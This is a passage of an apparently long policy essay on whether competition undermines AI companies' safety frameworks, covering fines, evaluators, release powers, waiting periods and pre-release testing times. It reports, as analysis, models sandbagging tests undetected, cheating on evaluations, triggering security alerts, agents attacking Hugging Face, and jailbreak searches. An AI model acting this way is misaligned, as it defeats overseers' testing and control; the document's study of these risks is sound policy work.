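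OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks now cover some internal use, but the companies still decide how much outsiders see and have a commercial reason to limit it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a clear example. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access and let it state its main conclusions freely, but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may be sincere, but readers still cannot check conclusions about one of the most important risks, because the evidence that would inform them would also help Anthropic's competitors.

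Anthropic's promises to delay can depend on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so a small difference in how it describes that speed can matter a great deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

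METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public would have had trouble noticing. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule out that explanation. He suggested that Congress demand the full report, which would let someone other than a competitor read the evidence.

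### Using only public models for AI research

In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton proposed that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research. He calculated from METR's data that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. He thinks this gap reduces transparency and intensifies the race. Under his rule, a company could not use a secret model to pull further ahead, and the public would see what the models used for research can do.

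Brinton admits that the rule would not slow AI development enough by itself. The rule could also add to the pressure that frameworks are supposed to resist, because a company that needed its newest model for research would have a strong reason to release it before the safeguards were ready.

The principle in his title also fits some dangers better than others. A model that might deceive its users or break out of its controls is probably at least as dangerous in a research laboratory as after release, because it may have access to the company's code and computers there. But if the danger is that criminals will use the model to make weapons, a few hundred vetted employees are much safer users than the public. A rule that treated the two cases alike would keep useful models from safety researchers for little benefit.

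Companies could probably evade it as well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, and Fable 5, the public version, restricts the AI research that a company would want to use its own model for. Regulators would have to decide whether releasing Fable 5 allowed Anthropic to use Mythos 5 without filters. Even if the public and internal models were identical, the company could run many more copies than its customers could afford. Regulators would also need access to the company's computers to know which models its staff were using.

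Brinton hopes the rule would still let the United States keep its lead over China. But releasing every research model would expose them all to distillation, so the rule would tend to shrink that lead as well as the leads of individual companies. A milder rule could require companies to wait a fixed period, such as 14 days, before using a new model in research. This would give testers some time without forcing a release, but it would not help the public see what the model can do.

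### Whether safety warnings protect established companies

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and they are often cheaper than the leading American models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American companies are warning of danger just as these models cut into their commercial advantage. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) goes further and attributes the executives' calls to a wish to keep control of the market. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest of its own, but it is right that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models.

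Masnick makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. The company says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but he thinks it wants to ban everything that makes them good. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter defending such models on the grounds that they increase competition and give customers more control. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence attracted attention, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia also has a stake in the outcome, since it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

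The main answer to these critics is that a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how the popularity of open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

This answer justifies restricting some models more than others. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, publishing its weights is dangerous regardless of the developer's nationality or the price. A rule that covered every model with that ability, including Anthropic's, would be hard to dismiss as protection for established companies. A general penalty for distillation is easier to dismiss, because it would apply even if the copied ability was harmless. The campaigns that Anthropic described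 in February mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which can help an attacker but are also abilities that Anthropic's customers pay for.

Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. According to an earlier Fortune report that Gioino cites, Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-source AI during the July attack after restrictions on American models had hampered its defence. Open models therefore have safety benefits as well as dangers, but companies that compete with them have little reason to mention the benefits.

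## The view that only law or agreement can change the incentive

A company that waits alone loses business to rivals that do not wait, so some people conclude that only a rule binding every company can make waiting affordable. In the earlier example, launching a month sooner was worth $2 billion. Perhaps $1.6 billion of that would come from customers won from a rival and $0.4 billion from an extra month of sales. A company that waits alone gives up the whole $2 billion. If a rule delays both companies by a month, they still launch in the same order, and the company loses only $0.4 billion. Its managers can therefore sincerely want such a rule and still refuse to wait without one.

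### What company leaders asked for in 2026

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* put this case to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and asked the government to support an international effort to build them.

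The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause later. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. Signing required no sacrifice from the companies, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept.

Amodei has gone further in his own essays. In June, the month before the petition, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws and limits on chip exports "are not enough". By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.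 He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His November essay outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and slower frontier development overall. OpenAI's leaders have moved toward a similar position. In September, Pachocki wrote that the companies' voluntary frameworks should become mandatory and that auditors, government agencies and international bodies should enforce them (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

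### Duties to publish a framework and follow it

Existing laws mostly take the mildest approach, which is to make a company write down its promises and then keep them.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
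| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks from general-purpose models |

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory writes a framework, reports to regulators on each model, and promises to go ahead with it only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself.

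Before these laws, a company that broke its framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now it risks a fine, and staff who report the breach have some protection. But a company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company in the opening example would not need to change its framework, since it does not require the wait.

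The American fines are also small compared with the gain from launching early. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At $2 billion a month, an early launch earns $1 million in about 22 minutes. A court could find several violations in one launch, but at $1 million each, it would have to find 2,000 to cancel one month's gain.

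The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, about what it would gain from three weeks of the early launch. The company would also consider how likely a fine is. If it puts the chance of a maximum fine at one in four, the expected fine is $375 million, which is less than the $2 billion it would gain by launching early. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to remove the gain.

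Larger fines also encourage companies to make vague promises, because a company can break only the promises it has made. If a company promises four weeks of laboratory tests, expects to break that promise at one launch in five, and would be fined $500 million each time, the promise costs it an average of $100 million per launch. A promise of "appropriate" tests would cost it almost nothing. With a $1 million fine, the precise promise costs only $200,000 per launch. Current American laws therefore give companies little reason to be vague, but also little reason to keep their promises.

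Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in late February 2026, nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave reasons other than the law, and the threat of a $1 million fine probably doesn't explain the change. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies that expect regulators to enforce their frameworks would have a stronger reason to weaken them first. A legislature can avoid this by setting the minimum itself, for example by naming the tests that every developer must finish before a launch. Auditing only whether a company followed its own policy would not remove the incentive to weaken that policy.

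### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Embedded evaluators address a different incentive, the temptation to cut corners out of outsiders' sight. An evaluator in the opening example would know that the biologists still had two weeks of work left. Amodei also considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can trust that its rival is doing the same.

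Karpf compares the voluntary version to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company could also keep evaluators away from its most sensitive work, or cut the most informative parts of their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed.

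Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give evaluators employee-like access, so that a company couldn't turn them away. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company, though paying them well from a levy on all developers would help with that. Even then, they could only report a bad decision, and the company could release the model anyway.

The main federal measure so far is weaker than what Amodei wants. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee everyone involved.

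The accord's four layers are a sensible design, and a company that followed them in good faith would probably catch more mistakes. But the accord creates no legal duty and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. A company could satisfy all four layers on paper by choosing an undemanding auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

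### Governments that can hold back a model

If no company may launch a model until it passes an official test, skipping safety work no longer gets anyone to market sooner. Amodei proposes that government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model, and that the government be able to block its training, internal use or release. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only under conditions set by the AI Act.

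The US government used such a power in 2026 without a law designed for it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and Nolan reported that OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. An executive order that month had asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

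A company making $2 billion a month would lose about $1.3 billion if its model were off the market for 19 days, more than a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. The threat of another order should therefore make companies much more careful than the state laws do, if they know what would prevent one. Nolan describes the government's interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A company that can't tell whether two more weeks of tests would satisfy officials may prefer to spend the money on lobbying them.

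Secrecy also makes the power easier to misuse. The same administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's demands over Claude. If officials do not publish their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether they withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. This is why Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process.

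The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of measuring these risks is so poor. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) still thinks the power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

A company could respond to a strict release test by keeping its best model for internal use, or by releasing a series of small updates, each just below the size that triggers a new test. The model might also do badly on the test on purpose, which OpenAI found Astra could do without being detected. Testers would therefore need access to the full-strength model and its training records, and the rule would have to count small updates together.

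### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. This delay would reduce what the company gains by rushing a model through training.

The delay to AI progress would be shorter than the waiting period, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would get as much done in 60 days with the old model as in 30 with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set it back 30 days. Lifland estimates the delay with a more detailed mathematical model, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement.

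| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Even over the six further generations of Claude that he imagines, the waits would total only 84 days. But Anthropic is giving something up while its rivals promise nothing similar, and it can test how such a rule works in practice. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading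 after the announcement, although the stock had been volatile for other reasons.

The rule depends heavily on definitions. A company could improve a model in small steps, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last, or use an unfinished model whose training never officially ends. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, since the two are often similar. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but inspectors would still have to distinguish what a company uses for research from what it uses to serve customers.

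### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman want a limit on the models themselves. Companies would agree on a ceiling and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. A company working on those safeguards would then have less reason to fear being overtaken by a rival. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that their essay does not say where the first ceiling should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

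They propose to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next fragment of text is as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

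Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on 4 December and objected that companies' scores are not comparable, because each company measures the loss on its own code. A company with very repetitive code would get a lower loss than a rival with an equally good model.

His more serious objection is that a ceiling on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The whole difference came from later training, which the ceiling would not limit. Kaplan warns that relying on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", which is consistent with what employees told Mills about models that learn to cheat for a higher score.

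A company close to the ceiling would also want a bad score, and could get one by testing its model on unusual code. A neutral body that gave every company the same secret test would prevent this and make the scores comparable, but it would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary tests because companies measure it before the training stages in which a model is most likely to learn to hide its abilities. It might work as one of several limits, alongside a measure of the finished model.

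### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and it is up to Congress to make exceptions.

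Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made a similar case when they sued the AI companies on 18 September 2026 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite the July petition.

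Public praise for an essay from several leaders is weak evidence of an agreement, and the essay says that some forms of coordination would need government support. But the lawsuit could discourage the companies from discussing even a narrow safety rule. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would therefore avoid the antitrust objection that a private agreement would face.

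Amodei has asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least allow them. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a reasonable compromise. Guidance could let companies share test methods and news of failures while forbidding them to agree on launch dates or prices. But it would not permit the agreed ceiling that Altman and Brockman want.

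### Whether the companies need new rules

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied in September that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down the frontier whenever they like because they are the frontier. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

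This argument is partly right. If the nearest competitor is four months behind, the two leaders could each spend another month on tests without losing first place to it. Altman partly accepted this when he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Sacks also has reason to worry about approvals, since a company could cite an official certificate in its defence when its model harms someone.

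But each leader also has to trust the other, which is hard to arrange without the kind of agreement the subscribers sued over. Liability has limits because victims may be unable to show which model contributed to the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Europe's new rules address a different difficulty by letting people harmed by defective software claim compensation, from 9 December 2026, without proving that the developer was careless.

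Karpf, objecting from the opposite side, wants much stronger rules but does not want the industry to write them. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but also that Amodei's proposals tend to suit Anthropic because they would force rivals to adopt practices it already has. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf would rather existing agencies acted, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more with the powers it has.

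This criticism applies less to the later waiting-period proposal, which restricts the most capable new models and so would hold back the leading company more than those trying to catch up. Still, legislators would be wise to get the thresholds and definitions from people with no financial stake in the outcome, since those details determine how easily a company can avoid each rule.

A federal law is not close to passing. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and can veto a bill.

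### Rivals abroad

An American law would slow American companies, and many people fear that China would then take the lead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a law delays its companies by five. If China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to three months. However, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that China's developers would slow down too, because they would have less to distil and steal from American companies. If they lost one month for every two that the Americans lost, the lead would still be five and a half months.

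This seems to leave room for a delay of some months, but the AI Futures Project does not think that is enough. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He also calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

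Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China too, but would keep the limits on chip exports during the talks. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't let either side check what the other is training, and without such checks each government would be tempted, as the companies are, to sign an agreement and carry on in secret.

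## How much time is given to testing before a release, and whether it matters

The testing period is the time between when testers get a model and when the company releases it. If a company's safety framework sets no minimum testing period, the company can shorten its tests without changing the framework. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum. If competition does outweigh the frameworks, testing periods should have shrunk as rivals drew closer.

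### The report that OpenAI had cut tests to days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after about six months of testing. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to test new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

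One source said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A week of testing would have missed them. But testers in 2025 had a better idea of what to look for, so they might have found them much sooner. Long testing matters most for new kinds of danger, for which nobody has a test ready.

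The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

OpenAI released its o3 model five days after the newspaper's report. METR had tested the model for 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, or three weeks according to METR. Some testers may well have had only "days", as the newspaper reported, but METR had longer.

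### Testing periods from 2023 to 2026

Most figures in the table come from a list by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and testers' reports, and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra. The testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Red-teamers are testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

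| Model | Release | Who tested | Testing period | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | About six months | Press reports |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Google's technical report |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks before launch | System card |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
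| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | System card and METR's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
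| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private red-teaming firms | More than a month | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | System card |

Testing periods fell sharply between GPT-4 and late 2024, but they have not fallen steadily since. The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to two or three weeks later in 2025. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. These samples are small, but they don't fit the idea that only OpenAI has a problem or that testing time always shrinks as competition grows.

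Most of the periods are still short by the standard that Europe has since adopted. Under the EU's code of practice of July 2025, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. GPT-5 came close, since METR got its first version of the model four weeks before the release and worked on it for three. Of the later models in the table, only GPT-5.6 met the standard.

GPT-5.6's testing period was longer partly because of the US government. The four firms started work on 3 June. R&D World reported that, after officials asked for a limited release, OpenAI released the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. Without that request, the firms might have had 23 days before the public launch instead of 36.

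A delayed release does not always give outside testers more time. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of its cyberattack capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026), yet Apollo Research still had only three days with it.

The table has one model from Google and none from xAI. Miclchen's list includes only releases with a published testing period, and many companies don't publish one even when outsiders have tested the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models METR has evaluated, and none are from Google or xAI. Miclchen's list also has a seven-month gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6, during which OpenAI and Anthropic released several frontier models.

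Companies reveal even less about how long their own staff test. Staff can begin while a model is still in training, so they usually have longer than outsiders, but a launch date can limit the time for their final checks too. Outside red-teamers had successive versions of GPT-4o for about 10 weeks before its launch. Yet Windows Central reported that OpenAI's safety team had little time for its own tests, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran them. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's event, but it does not prove on its own that the conference was the reason for the rush.

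### Late and missing system cards

Even these partial figures depend on companies publishing system cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

A system card can also leave out the strongest version of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. With GPT-5, OpenAI had explained that the Pro version was the same model using extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once, so OpenAI relied on its tests of the ordinary version. This is reasonable for checking what a model refuses to do, but less so for measuring dangerous abilities, because people pay for the Pro version to get better results on hard tasks.

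A company that has not published test results may still have tested its model thoroughly, but nobody outside the company can tell. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which should make late reports rarer. The law does not require them to state how long the tests lasted.

### What a launch date cuts first

Automated tests take hours or days, and a company can speed them up by using more computers. Tests that depend on people are much harder to speed up. In a laboratory trial, for example, volunteers try to carry out a procedure with or without the model's help, and they have to wait for cells to grow no matter how many supervisors the company hires.

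Testing fine-tuned models also takes time, as well as custom datasets, computing power and outside experts. Testers train a copy of the model on specialised material, such as biology data, to find out what a determined user could get it to do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

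Expert probing is more flexible, but its quality falls quickly when time is short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can use existing tests and simple prompts, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. Twenty business days allow time for all of this work. More time can also help the company, because testers who can check their results are less likely to overstate a danger.

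This reasoning assumes the number of testers stays the same. A company could make up for some lost days by paying for more testers or giving them better access to the model. Extra testers help least when each test depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model 21 days after finishing it. Experts probe it for 10 days, engineers spend seven fixing the flaws, and the experts spend four checking the repairs. Automated tests take two days and run alongside this work. If the company moves the launch up a week because of a rival's announcement, it could cut the probing to three days, or cut it to seven and skip the check on the repairs. Either way, it can still run all the automated tests and include a full set of scores in the system card.

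The company could save time by giving the experts an unfinished version earlier. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a lot in the 20 business days before its release, so the experts may test something too different from the final product. The best compromise is probably to start early and repeat the most important tests on the finished model.

The testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows several of these pressures. Apollo Research received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and had fewer than 12 days to work with it. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

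Anthropic discussed time pressure in the system card. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, quotes the main admission, that staff short of time had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Using an older model that had already passed its tests would have reduced this risk, but that model would also have been weaker at programming.

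In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that the testers had not had enough time. He had made the same complaint about OpenAI, and now even Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days with them. But he added that he would probably have accepted the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, so a model that was tested too little may still be safe to release.

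### The companies' case for shorter tests

OpenAI's main answer in 2025 was that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The number of days can understate the amount of testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, tricks that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. That would take about a month on 1,000 GPUs or three days on 10,000. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and OpenAI reduced that to zero before the launch.

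But UK AISI then tested the same safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the system that checked the model's answers. Even so, human experts quickly found gaps that an enormous automated search had missed. Automation saves the most time on known problems, which OpenAI can test for in every version of a model with little extra effort.

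Companies can also reply that many releases are small updates. METR, for example, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on a model it had examined for three weeks. OpenAI did not run its tests for the Critical biology threshold on GPT-6 Luna, because the model scored below an earlier one on all the easier tests. Repeating a laboratory trial would be wasteful for a model that is clearly weaker than one already in use.

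The argument is less convincing if each update is compared only with the one before it. Ten updates that each make a model 5% more capable make it about 63% more capable in total. METR avoided this problem by referring back to its full study of GPT-5.

The older model must also have had the same kind of users. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 remained low with its safeguards in place. But only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, and experience with a few vetted organisations is weak evidence about what the general public will do with a somewhat weaker model.

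The companies' remaining argument is that testing continues after launch. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 during its partner-only release and after its general release, and it has a team that responds to newly reported jailbreaks. This lets OpenAI block a new jailbreak as soon as it learns of it, but OpenAI can't take back an answer that an attacker has already received. A company that relies on later fixes should therefore spend its limited testing time before launch on harms it couldn't undo.

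### Dangers that testers found late or missed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful test of the companies' reply because it was small and OpenAI started to withdraw it within days. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them far too readily, even about harmful ideas. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

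OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or managers who gave more weight to the experts' unease. Another week of the same automated tests would not have helped. Extra time might have let someone follow up on the experts' comments, but only if the launch date could move.

Testers also noticed early signs of the behaviour behind the more serious incidents of 2026. When UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's systems. The model tried to cheat in 12% of the institute's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July, the same month its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

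METR (2026) also examined GPT-5.6 Sol, and found so much cheating that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably. It tried to estimate how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for the model to succeed in half its attempts. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 to 11,400 hours. More time might have let METR repair the tasks and run them again.

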